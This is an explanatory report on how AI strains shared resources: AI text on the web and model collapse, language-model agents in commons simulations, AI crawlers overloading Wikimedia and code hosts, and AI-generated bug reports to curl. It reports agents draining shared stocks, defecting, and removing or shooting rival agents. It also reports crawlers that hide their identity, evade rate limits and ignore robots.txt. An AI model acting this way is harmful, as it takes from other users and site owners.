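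The example overstates how much developers can learn from one another, because real developers already share much of their data. The experiment does too, because the models generated the pooled text from questions in the three private data sets, which made it directly relevant to the tests. Text on the open web would rarely match the tests so closely.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues gathered about 26,000 real requests that have many possible good answers. They found that individual models tended to repeat themselves and that models from different companies produced strikingly similar text. This is a monoculture in the sense used earlier. Models learning from one another's output could have caused it, but so could shared web data and similar training methods. Vu and colleagues say that much more work is needed to separate the causes.

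### How much of the web AI has written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Among English-only pages, the share was 32.8%. The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

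These figures depend on software that guesses whether AI wrote a text, and it makes many mistakes. Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI text to find. Their main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages. In benchmark tests, it caught about 72% of fully AI-written English text but only 36% of AI text in other languages. A basic correction for both kinds of error is

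true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

With the English error rates, the detector would flag about 27% of pages if the true share were 33%. Visokay and colleagues instead used a model that lets the error rates vary by page type. They also ran a second detector on the English pages.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same archive and an Open Pangram detector but reported a much lower figure, with significant signs of AI writing on 10% of English pages in July 2026. They did not correct for AI-written pages the detector missed, but that can't explain most of the difference. Pew Research Center, which published the study, puts the detector's false-positive rate at around 1%. With that rate and the same detection rate, the formula raises the 10% to only about 13%. The two teams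 also prepared the pages differently and chose their own cutoffs for flagging a page, and Visokay and colleagues left out very short pages. The share of English pages with AI writing is therefore much less certain than the narrow range around either estimate suggests.

New pages contain more AI text than the web as a whole. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated that by mid-2025, AI had written or helped to write about 35% of newly published websites. Bestvater and colleagues also found signs of AI in 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. Graphite found that about half of new English articles were written mainly by AI, a share that has barely changed since early 2025. Each of its three detectors had a false-positive rate below 2%, and on average they missed less than 2%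 of AI articles. However, Graphite measured the miss rate only on AI articles that no person had edited.

Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and that pages in general grew more alike in months with more AI text. They found no significant fall in factual accuracy or variety of style. The loss of variety in meaning is more relevant to model collapse because it suggests that the shared data are narrowing. Comparable figures for images across the whole web don't yet exist.

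### Whether deployed models have suffered

*Model Collapse*, published in July 2026, notes that researchers have observed collapse mainly in experiments. AI models have continued to improve while the AI share of the web has grown, so any harm has been smaller than the gains from better methods, more computing power and other data. The models might still have been better with cleaner data. To find out, a developer would have to train two large models that differed only in whether their data included AI-written pages, then compare them on rare subjects as well as popular ones, because average scores could hide a loss that affects few questions.

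This is therefore only a possible case of accidental steering. No publisher intended the way the web has changed, and it is clear how the change could affect the developers' metric, but there is no evidence yet that the metric has failed.

Developers also train models on AI text deliberately. Vu and colleagues report that Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic textbooks, including some meant to fill gaps in mathematical reasoning. Such data can help because the developer chooses what the text covers and can check it before training. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to have little effect on the later stages of training, which mostly use newly made data instead of web pages.

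### Filters, labels and older text

A developer could run a detector on its data and discard every page it flags. If 33% of English pages contain AI text and the detector has Open Pangram's error rates, about 12% of the remaining pages would still contain AI text. The developer would also have discarded 4.5% of the human-written pages. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that mix English with another language, though people must have written nearly all of them. A filter meant to protect rare kinds of text could therefore remove some of them.

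A gentler method is to keep all the text but give more weight to whatever a detector classifies as human-written. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) tested this in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. They trained models over several generations on a mixture of human text and AI continuations, and the weighting prevented collapse.

Checking whether AI text is correct can work better than checking who wrote it. Suppose a model gets 70% of its sums right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. About 91% of the accepted answers are then correct, so the next model learns from better data than the last one produced. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found that even imperfect checkers could prevent collapse in a mathematical task and in news summaries. But a checker that tests only for accuracy does not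 restore variety. If descriptions of albatrosses have disappeared from the data, accepting more correct descriptions of sparrows won't replace them.

AI companies could make filtering easier by labelling their models' output. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies share the information needed to trace it. Several countries already have rules that rely on detectors or on watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a text. Dolezal and colleagues warn that people can easily get around watermarks. They suggest that certifying human work may be better, using cryptographic records of where a file came from, like those of the C2PA standard.

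Labelling is also a social dilemma. A company that marks its output bears the cost and may lose customers who want to hide that they used AI, while every other company gets cleaner training data.

Text from before 2022 needs no label. Shumailov and colleagues expect companies that collected it early to have an advantage, although Common Crawl's old snapshots are open to everyone. Old books are another source, and TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reported in July 2026 that AI companies were buying them in orders of 1,000 to a million copies. But an archive from 2021 contains nothing about later events, so developers still need recent text. They could reduce the share of AI text in it by choosing sites carefully. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the sites with the most important links to them, compared with 27.5% at the edge of the web, and on about 6% of pages from .edu and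 .gov sites. Small businesses, local clubs and personal sites are also at the edge, so a developer that avoids those sites will lose some of the rare material it is trying to protect.

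## Learning agents depleting a shared resource

A ton of fish that one boat catches is no longer there for the others, whereas reading human writing on the web doesn't use it up. The fish left behind breed, so this month's catch also affects how many there will be next month. Several boats can therefore fish a stock to nothing, even though each would earn more over the years if the stock lasted. AI agents have repeatedly done the same in experiments. An experimenter can change the information agents get without changing their goals, which helps to separate the effects of missing information from those of selfish goals.

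### A lake that holds 100 tons

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five AI agents fish the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. The simulation lasts 12 months.

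If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and double to 100, so the agents can continue indefinitely. If each takes 12, 40 remain and double to 80. The next month, 20 remain and double to 40. In the third month, the agents try to take 60 tons and empty the lake.

| Monthly catch each agent aims for | Lake at start of month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Total per agent over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
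| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| 11 | 100 | 90 | 70 | 30 | 39 |
| 12 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 32 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

One extra ton a month costs every agent about two-thirds of its income. Small excesses do so much damage because the shortfall doubles. If the lake is D tons short of 100 and the agents together take 50 + e tons, then

next month's shortfall = 2 × (D + e)

Even if only one agent takes 11 tons a month and the other four take 10 each, the shortfall grows from 2 tons to 6, 14, 30 and then 62. By the sixth month, the lake holds 38 tons and the agents try to take 51.

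### Fleets that see only their own catch

Suppose four regional fleets have fished a lake for years, each taking 12 tons a month. The fish stock always recovers from their combined catch of 48 tons. Then a fifth fleet arrives and starts taking 12 tons a month as well. Each fleet lands 12 tons in the first month, 12 in the second, 8 in the third, and nothing after that.

Each fleet wants a lasting income and uses its monthly catch as a proxy for it, but the catch gives no warning until the month in which the last fish disappear. The four original fleets have changed nothing, but the newcomer has moved the lake out of the range in which a catch of 12 tons was a good sign of lasting income. This accidental steering would stop if somebody published the size of the fish stock. After the first month, the fleets would see 80 tons instead of 100, and they could restore the stock by catching 6 tons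 each for one month.

If the fleets can see the stock and still overfish, the problem is different. When the other four take 10 tons each a month, the fifth can either take 10 a month or take the remaining 60 at once. Taking 60 tons at once yields only as much as six months of taking 10, so a selfish fleet that plans further ahead should hold back. But if it expects the others to empty the lake, it should take what it can, because they will catch whatever it leaves. The fleets are then in a social dilemma, and publishing the size of the stock won't solve it.

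### Apple pickers that get too good

The agents that Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* began with no idea that a resource can run out. They moved around a grid and earned rewards by collecting apples. How fast an apple grew back depended on how many others remained within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
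|---|---|---|
| More than 4 | 10% | 10 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| None | 0 | For ever |

Each game lasted 1,000 steps, after which all the apples came back. Each agent saw only part of the map and learned separately from its own rewards, using a version of the Q-learning method from the pricing experiments. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps, but firing it earned no reward in itself.

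For about the first 900 games, apples stayed plentiful. The agents began by moving at random, collected almost as many apples as they ever would, and gradually learned to head for the densest patches. The harvest then collapsed to less than half of what the agents had collected per game when moving at random. At that low point, they stripped the map about halfway through each game.

The agents ended up with fewer apples than when they moved randomly, because random movement had left apples standing and skilled picking didn't. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gets the whole apple, but no more apples grow there, and most of that loss falls on other agents. A single agent on a smaller map, where it bore the full loss itself, learned to harvest sustainably, so the learning method could discover restraint when restraint benefited the agent.

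From about game 1,500, the harvest recovered and eventually slightly exceeded its original level, because the agents had learned to shoot each other. With some of them always out of the game, fewer were picking at any moment and the apples had time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam the agents used to shoot, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It guarded a small territory, kept it well stocked and collected more apples than the others, which stripped most of the rest of the map. On maps where walls made territories easier to defend, harvests became more unequal. Shooting was also a social dilemma. Late in training, each agent did better as a shooter, whatever the others did, but the group collected the most when seven of its members did not shoot.

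### Testing for a wrong model

GovSim's agents know much more than the apple pickers. Piatti and colleagues told them how the fish reproduce, showed them how much fish was in the lake and announced every agent's catch. The researchers instructed each agent to maximize its long-run income, and encouraged neither cooperation nor greed. They also wrote two versions with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river.

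Most of the language models emptied the resource in the first month. Across the three versions, GPT-4o did best, lasting all 12 months in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus (47%), GPT-4-turbo (40%), Qwen-110B (20%) and GPT-4 (7%). The other models never lasted the year. The four best models overused the resource by 22% more when they couldn't talk. More than half of the agents' discussion was negotiation, and they usually agreed on limits at or below the safe level.

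The most informative test added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a specified amount. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where people judge an act by asking, "What if everybody does that?" The table shows how many of the five runs lasted 12 months, without and with the sentence.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
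|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 → 5 | 1 → 5 | 2 → 5 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 → 5 | 0 → 5 | 1 → 5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 → 5 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The sentence often prevented collapse, though it didn't change what the agents earned or what they were supposed to want. This is good evidence that they had failed partly because they misunderstood the situation. If they had already understood the consequences and simply preferred a quick profit, the sentence should have made little difference. The differences between the columns also support this explanation. Greed would presumably have emptied all three resources alike, but GPT-4o always preserved the fish and usually ruined the pasture.

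A replication by Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, has an even clearer example. In every run with GPT-4o-mini, each agent caught exactly 20 tons in the first month, so together they divided the whole lake equally and left no fish to breed. With the extra sentence, the agents took the greatest sustainable catch for all 12 months. The same model also lasted 12 months without the sentence when its task was to clear rubbish from a shared house, even though the arithmetic was the same.

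The test is hard to interpret, though, because the sentence could help in several ways. It gives agents the safe catch, so they don't have to calculate it, gives all five the same number to agree on, and may remind them to be fair. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves the sentence out of its own GovSim experiments because it would supply the reasoning that agents are supposed to produce. A fairer test might only prompt agents to think ahead. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a similar 2025 study, in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences managed a resource better than short-sighted ones. An agent that the sentence doesn't help also isn't necessarily selfish, since Mistral-7B, for example, may not have understood it.

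Piatti and colleagues also added a newcomer who hadn't seen the earlier months and was told to make money without caring whether any fish were left. The share of GPT-4o groups that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

### Selfish agents would have saved the reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* instead calculates what selfish agents would have done. In its experiment, four copies of a language model each tried to maintain their own electricity supply and could draw on a shared reserve that partly refilled each day. They couldn't talk or see each other's withdrawals. When their combined needs were no more than the reserve could replace, copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept the reserve in good condition. When needs were 20% above that amount, the agents nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of 30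 runs, although they could have saved it by using less.

The researchers then worked out how purely selfish agents following simple fixed strategies would behave. These agents preserved the reserve when they valued each round 95% as much as the one before, but drained it when that figure was 90%. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the failure. The models acted like selfish agents that were too impatient, but poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills would produce the same behavior.

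### Newer models and more reasoning

The 2024 survival rates are out of date. Curvo and colleagues confirmed the main results for the models they retested, but found that DeepSeek-V3, a newer open-weight model, lasted the full year with almost the maximum catch. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models on a harder version of the fishery, where each agent needs 7 tons a month and drops out for good if its catch and savings don't cover that. The normal lake can supply 50 tons a month, more than the 35 that five agents need.

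On that lake, all five agents survived the year in 52.5% of runs. GPT-5.4 Mini achieved this in every run, so success no longer requires a company's largest model. Claude Haiku 4.5 emptied the lake in all five of its runs, usually by the third month. Mistral Large 3 preserved the lake every time, but most of its agents caught too little to survive.

Single agents now rarely take more than the whole group's safe catch. In Rehm's experiments, this happened in at most about 1% of harvests, but the combined catch on the normal lake was still too high in 21% of rounds. The remaining collapses seem to come mainly from moderate catches that add up to too much, as with the five fleets.

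Several studies in 2025 suggested that reasoning would make matters worse. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a game in which four players can each keep their points or put them into a pool, which is doubled and split equally, so each point put in returns half a point to every player. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, contributed in 20. Over ten rounds, groups of four o1 players earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o players. The drop was much smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which contributed in 99 trials without extended reasoning and 93 with it.

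Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar but less uniform pattern in a seven-player game. On average, Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens and o1-mini contributed 5.4. But o3-mini on its highest reasoning setting contributed 12.6, close to GPT-4o's 13.7.

Players in these games know the rules and have no fish stock to misjudge. Keeping the points earns a player more in any single round, and a model that reasons more carefully is more likely to notice this. One would therefore expect reasoning to hurt in a social dilemma and to help agents that have misunderstood how a resource grows back.

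The newer results fit this only loosely. In the electricity experiment, more reasoning made Gemini much less wasteful but did not help GPT or Grok. In Rehm's hardest fishery, where the lake shrinks until it can feed only four agents, reasoning raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. The agents did this by voting members out, which most people would hardly call cooperation. Still, it is no longer safe to generalize that reasoning makes AI agents worse at sharing a resource.

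### Quotas, sanctions and monitoring

Rehm's agents could also make laws, which they wrote as short computer programs and voted on. The simulation enforced the laws automatically. The agents proposed catch limits most often. On the normal lake, lawmaking raised the share of runs without starvation from 52.5% to 75%. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no runs without starvation to four out of five, but Mistral Small 4 dropped from three to one. The overall gain is promising but uncertain, because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

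A quota also has to change with the size of the stock. Ten tons each is safe when the lake is full, but if a bad month leaves only 80 tons, the same quota reduces the stock to 60 tons, then 20, then zero.

Laws did little when fish were scarce. Agents often proposed removing members, but across all the lakes they passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named who would be removed. A shared fund worked better. When the group on the hardest lake started with 100 units in a common treasury, 11 of 40 runs avoided starvation, compared with one of 40 without it. In ten of those 11, all five agents survived. The fund removed much of the conflict by making it unnecessary to sacrifice anyone.

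The evidence on sanctions is mixed. In the game Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, players could join a group whose members could reward or fine one another. A fine cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o nearly always joined and contributed well, but they gave rewards and hardly ever fined anyone. The o3-mini model on its highest setting relied most on fines and earned the least. People in the original human experiment used more punishments than rewards and contributed 18.3 tokens on average, so fines can accompany cooperation.

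Monitoring is harder to assess separately, because GovSim announces the catches just before discussion begins. Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups show how monitoring and discussion can work together. With one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the GPT-4o-mini agent took too much in the first month. The others pointed this out, it cut its catch, and the lake lasted the year in every run. With three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, the lake was empty before any agent could object.

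### Ostrom's conditions

Human communities have worked on this problem for much longer. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that local users had managed for generations, and compared them with others that had failed. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to share. Some of these conditions have rough counterparts in the AI experiments.

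| Ostrom's condition | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | The apple picker that guarded a territory |
| Rules that suit local conditions | A quota that falls with the stock |
| Users can help change the rules | Rehm's agents voting on laws |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | GovSim's announcement of every catch |
| Penalties that start small and increase | Fines, though the experiments did not require them to increase |
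| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | GovSim's monthly discussion, loosely |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organize | None |
| Several layers of organization for large systems | None |

Monitoring and suitable rules mainly reduce ignorance, while penalties reduce temptation. They also support each other. A fisher who knows the safe catch has little reason to stick to it unless the others do too, and monitoring lets everyone check. Checking is easier with five boats on one lake than with thousands of users who never meet, and Ostrom's last condition addresses these larger groups.

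## AI agents overloading shared websites and software projects

Public websites also have thousands of users who never meet but share servers that can answer only so many requests a second. Overuse makes everyone wait, but a site usually recovers soon after demand drops, whereas overfishing can destroy a fish stock. Site owners planned their capacity for human readers, and AI companies' crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, now use a large part of it. The volunteers who maintain free software have a similar problem with AI-written bug reports and code, because a person has to check them.

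### How delays grow as a server fills up

Suppose a server needs 10 milliseconds for an average request, so it can handle 100 a second. Requests arrive at random moments, and some take longer than others, so a queue sometimes forms even when the server has time to spare. In the standard model of a single queue,

average time per request = service time / (1 − load)

Here load is the share of the server's capacity in use, and the time includes waiting.

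| Requests per second | Load | Average time in service times | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 2 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 80% | 5 | 0.05 |
| 95 | 95% | 20 | 0.2 |
| 98 | 98% | 50 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 99% | 100 | 1 |

At 100%, the queue grows without limit.

Now suppose the server gets 98 requests a second and a new agent adds one more each second. All requests then take 1 second, up from 0.5 before the agent arrived, so each second the agent adds 49 seconds to other users' combined waiting time. It bears only a fiftieth of the delay it causes. At 50% load, the agent's own wait and the total extra wait for everyone else would each be about 0.02 seconds. The agent can't detect this difference in its effect on others because it measures only its own response time, and a one-second wait matters little when nobody is watching the program.

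Automatic retries make this worse. Many programs give up on a slow request and send it again. Suppose they all do so after half a second, while the server still finishes the request they abandoned. Then

total requests = new requests + total requests × chance of taking over half a second

In this model, the chance that a request is retried is exp(−0.5 × (100 − total requests per second)). With 90 new requests a second, retries raise the total only to about 91. With 91 new requests a second, the total keeps rising because delays cause retries, which cause longer delays, until the server can't keep up. Without retries, the server would have answered those 91 requests in an average of 0.11 seconds each.

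Even with 90 new requests, a brief burst that raises the total to 94 can start the same spiral, which continues after the burst ends. The calculation is simplified because it treats retries as arriving at random moments. The usual remedy is for programs to wait longer after each failure, but this protects the server only if most of them do it. The agents that overloaded the shared job queue in Anthropic's experiment evidently didn't wait long enough.

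Hammond and colleagues list information asymmetries and destabilising dynamics among their risk factors for groups of AI agents. The server example has both, because no agent can see the queue and each agent's reaction to a delay makes the delay longer.

### Crawlers on Wikimedia and open-source sites

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also hosts 144 million images, videos and other files that anyone may reuse. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used to download these files had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because programs were collecting images for AI models.

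Crawlers strain Wikimedia's servers more than their share of page views suggests. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently requested pages in regional data centers and fetches everything else from a central one, which takes more resources. People mostly read the same popular articles, which are already stored regionally, while crawlers also request pages that nobody has opened for a long time. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic. If both figures cover the same requests, a bot's page view was more than three times as likely as a person's to fall in that category.

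*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of AI search agents, cites an experiment in which the share of requests that missed a cache doubled once AI traffic reached 25%. If a site's central servers were running at 45% load, doubling the misses would raise it to 90%. By the queue formula, the average request to those servers would then take 10 service times instead of 1.8.

When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, crawlers were already using much of the Wikimedia network capacity that would normally absorb a surge in traffic. The site could handle the more than 2.8 million views his English Wikipedia page received in a day, but many people also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, which doubled network traffic. Some connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers.

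Some crawling is wasteful. At kernel.org, which hosts the source code of the Linux operating system, anyone can copy a project's entire history with one command. Scrapers instead request a separate web page for each change. The site has 922 copies of a project with about 1.48 million changes, so scrapers can request several billion addresses and get mostly duplicates. Ryabitsev (2026) reports in *Creepy crawlies* that 14 processor cores do nothing but prepare these pages, which is more than all legitimate use of the site requires. Ryabitsev thinks AI companies want the material partly because people wrote so much of it before AI could. If so, the growing amount of AI text elsewhere on the web adds to the load on sites like this one.

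Smaller hosts have gone offline. *FOSS infrastructure is under attack by AI companies* (thelibre.news, 2025) reported that crawlers had caused severe outages at SourceHut, a code-hosting service. Another crawler temporarily kept developers at KDE, a free-software project, from reaching their own code server.

### When a visit no longer means a reader

A page view used to be a fair sign that somebody was reading. Bots made more than 88 billion Wikipedia page views in 2025, according to Pew Research Center, while Wikimedia reported that human views fell by roughly 8%. Total views can therefore rise while Wikimedia loses readers, some of whom might have become editors or donors.

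Commercial publishers tolerated search engines' crawlers because the engines sent them visitors. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) gives figures from Cloudflare, which routes over 16% of internet traffic. In mid-2025, Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor Google sent to a site, while OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. Anthropic's figure was below 2,000 by July 2026, according to *terms.txt* (2026), but Anthropic was dividing its traffic among several crawlers at the time, so part of the drop may be due to a change in what Cloudflare counted.

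Better information would remove some of this load. Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, say that several teams at one large company may collect the same data because the company lacks an overview, and that newcomers don't understand what their crawling costs. Copying kernel.org's data the simple way would save work for both the crawlers and the site. But a less burdensome alternative to crawling doesn't always exist. One reader of Mueller and colleagues' article pointed out that Wikimedia had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade. Mueller replied that crawlers also took material available in bulk, and that companies probably preferred one tool that worked on every site.

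Other operators overload sites knowingly. Petrillo and Müller describe crawlers that get around rate limits, hide their identity and ignore robots.txt, the file that lists the pages a site's owners don't want crawlers to visit. This part of the problem is a social dilemma, because a company whose crawler follows sites' rules gets less data than its rivals. Hammond and colleagues would call this a selection pressure, since the competition favors crawlers that break the rules.

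### Security reports for curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and both Apple and Microsoft include it in their operating systems. Its maintainers used to run a bug bounty, which paid people for finding security flaws. A long, detailed report once suggested that its sender had studied the code, because few people would spend hours describing a flaw they hadn't checked. With a language model, anyone can produce the detail in minutes, but a maintainer still has to find out whether it is true.

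Slashdot's *Curl Creator Mulls Nixing Bug Bounty Awards To Stop AI Slop* (2025) reports that by early July 2025, about 20% of that year's submissions to curl's bug bounty program were worthless AI text. Only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, so the maintainers were reading about 20 reports to find each one.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, tried several remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned people, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped only somewhat. The project closed the bounty program on 1 February 2026.

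Then the reports improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg said that worthless reports were no longer a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same as before AI. Nearly every report still involved AI. Ending the payments may have helped, but developers from more than 20 other projects told him they saw the same trend, which suggests that much of the improvement came from better AI tools.

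This didn't reduce the maintainers' work. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and each was about three times as likely to be real as in the first half of that year, so there were roughly six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. Stenberg expected close to 50 for the whole of 2026, but by November the project had confirmed 81.

The two problems need different remedies. In 2025, a detailed report no longer showed that anyone had done careful work. By the spring of 2026, the reports were mostly accurate again, but there were too many of them. Finding another real flaw makes curl safer only if somebody has time to fix it. When time is short, a report about a trivial flaw can delay work on a serious one. The person who sends it can't see the delay and has good reason to think they are helping.

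The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so they could recover. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, says they felt relief within days and resumed reviewing delayed improvements. No emergency occurred, though it was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything. Refusing reports permanently would be much riskier. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including one so serious that the project moved the release up.

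Since 26 October, curl has handled minor vulnerabilities in public so that more people can help. This also gives attackers a little more time to use a flaw before people install the fix. The project had asked to join a scanning service run by Anthropic, and on 5 November the service reported 45 vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one report had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. *curl on OSS-Scanner* calls the reports high quality, since 41 of the 45 identified something worth fixing, but Stenberg was reconsidering whether to stay in the program because the findings were so minor.

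### Rushed patches and the November 2026 outages

A fix also makes work for everyone who has to install it, and a rushed installation can break something else. In November 2026, faults hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the faults.

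An outage at the NSA may have been indirectly connected with AI, which had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after patching and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that its network had gone offline during routine maintenance. Microsoft blamed its own outage partly on a hidden defect in a network fix and said that AI agents were not the cause. The week's events are evidence that hurried repairs can cause faults, but not that AI agents jointly caused a wave of outages.

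### Twice as much code with no more reversals

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by how many of each engineer's pull requests, or proposed code changes, were accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 802 developers and found little sign that they had split their work into smaller pieces to raise the count, as Goodhart's law would suggest. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and the extra changes included proportionally more new features and bug fixes.

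| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of changes accepted | 91% | 85% |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that undid earlier ones declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Output was rising across the company for other reasons too, so He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase to AI than the raw figures show. Their main estimate is 1.46 times as many changes per developer.

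This is good evidence that more AI-written code need not cause a sudden fall in quality. But the company had advantages that curl lacks, since it employed its contributors, knew who they were and could pay for automated reviewers. It also avoided a growing queue by having people check less. The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment. A faulty change is reversed only if somebody notices the fault, so with people checking less, a stable rate of reversals is less reassuring than it would have been before. That rate may also miss defects that take months to appear.

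Human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable AI use in 17% of the pull requests it examined by the end of its study. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes with no sign of AI. The amount of code may therefore be reducing the attention that every contributor gets, whether or not they use AI, although the code may simply have needed fewer comments.

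AI-written code can take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code. It also cites a study that found many AI-written pull requests got no review at all.

### Agents as buyers and sellers

Agents could also use up capacity on both sides of an exchange if customers' agents contacted many businesses and the businesses' agents all replied. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which AI agents search for businesses, ask questions and pay on behalf of customers, while other agents answer for the businesses. Because the researchers made up the customers' needs and the businesses' prices, they could calculate how good each purchase was for the customer.

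The best models came close to the ideal result when the search gave them suitable options, but did much worse as the market grew. They also strongly favored the first offer they received, so a business gained far more from answering quickly than from offering something better. If real agents behaved the same way, businesses would have a reason to keep their agents answering constantly, and customers would be no better off. The simulation has no human shoppers and doesn't measure server load, so this is only a plausible extension of its results.

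### Rate limits, identification and payment

The simplest defense is a rate limit, which caps how much each user can request. Wikimedia's policy of April 2025 asked bots to download media files over at most two connections, at no more than 25 megabits a second. One crawler can do little harm at that speed. But the limit also applies to an archivist who wants a complete copy of the collection, a use that Wikimedia's own principles support. Even if the 144 million files averaged one megabyte each, copying them all would take about a year and a half.

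A site can set looser limits for users it can identify. In March 2026, about a third of requests to Wikimedia's APIs came from unidentified sources. Tweed (2026), in *New global API rate limits*, announced low limits for anonymous requests and higher ones for identified senders. Tweed warned that the limits could affect a small number of very active bots and tools, including some that volunteers use to maintain the wikis. Wikimedia had previously suggested that bots not log in, because logging in can make it harder to serve responses from a cache, but Tweed expected little effect.

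A bot's name is easy to fake. Petrillo and Müller point out that anyone can call their program "AIbot", and that a response to one badly behaved bot can affect everybody who reuses the data. Cryptographic signatures would make false names harder to use, and curl now has experimental support for signing web requests. With signed requests, a site could recognize an operator by its key and limit only that operator. However, anonymous access would probably get worse for honest users, and anyone with a small research project would have to register with each site or with an authority the sites trust.

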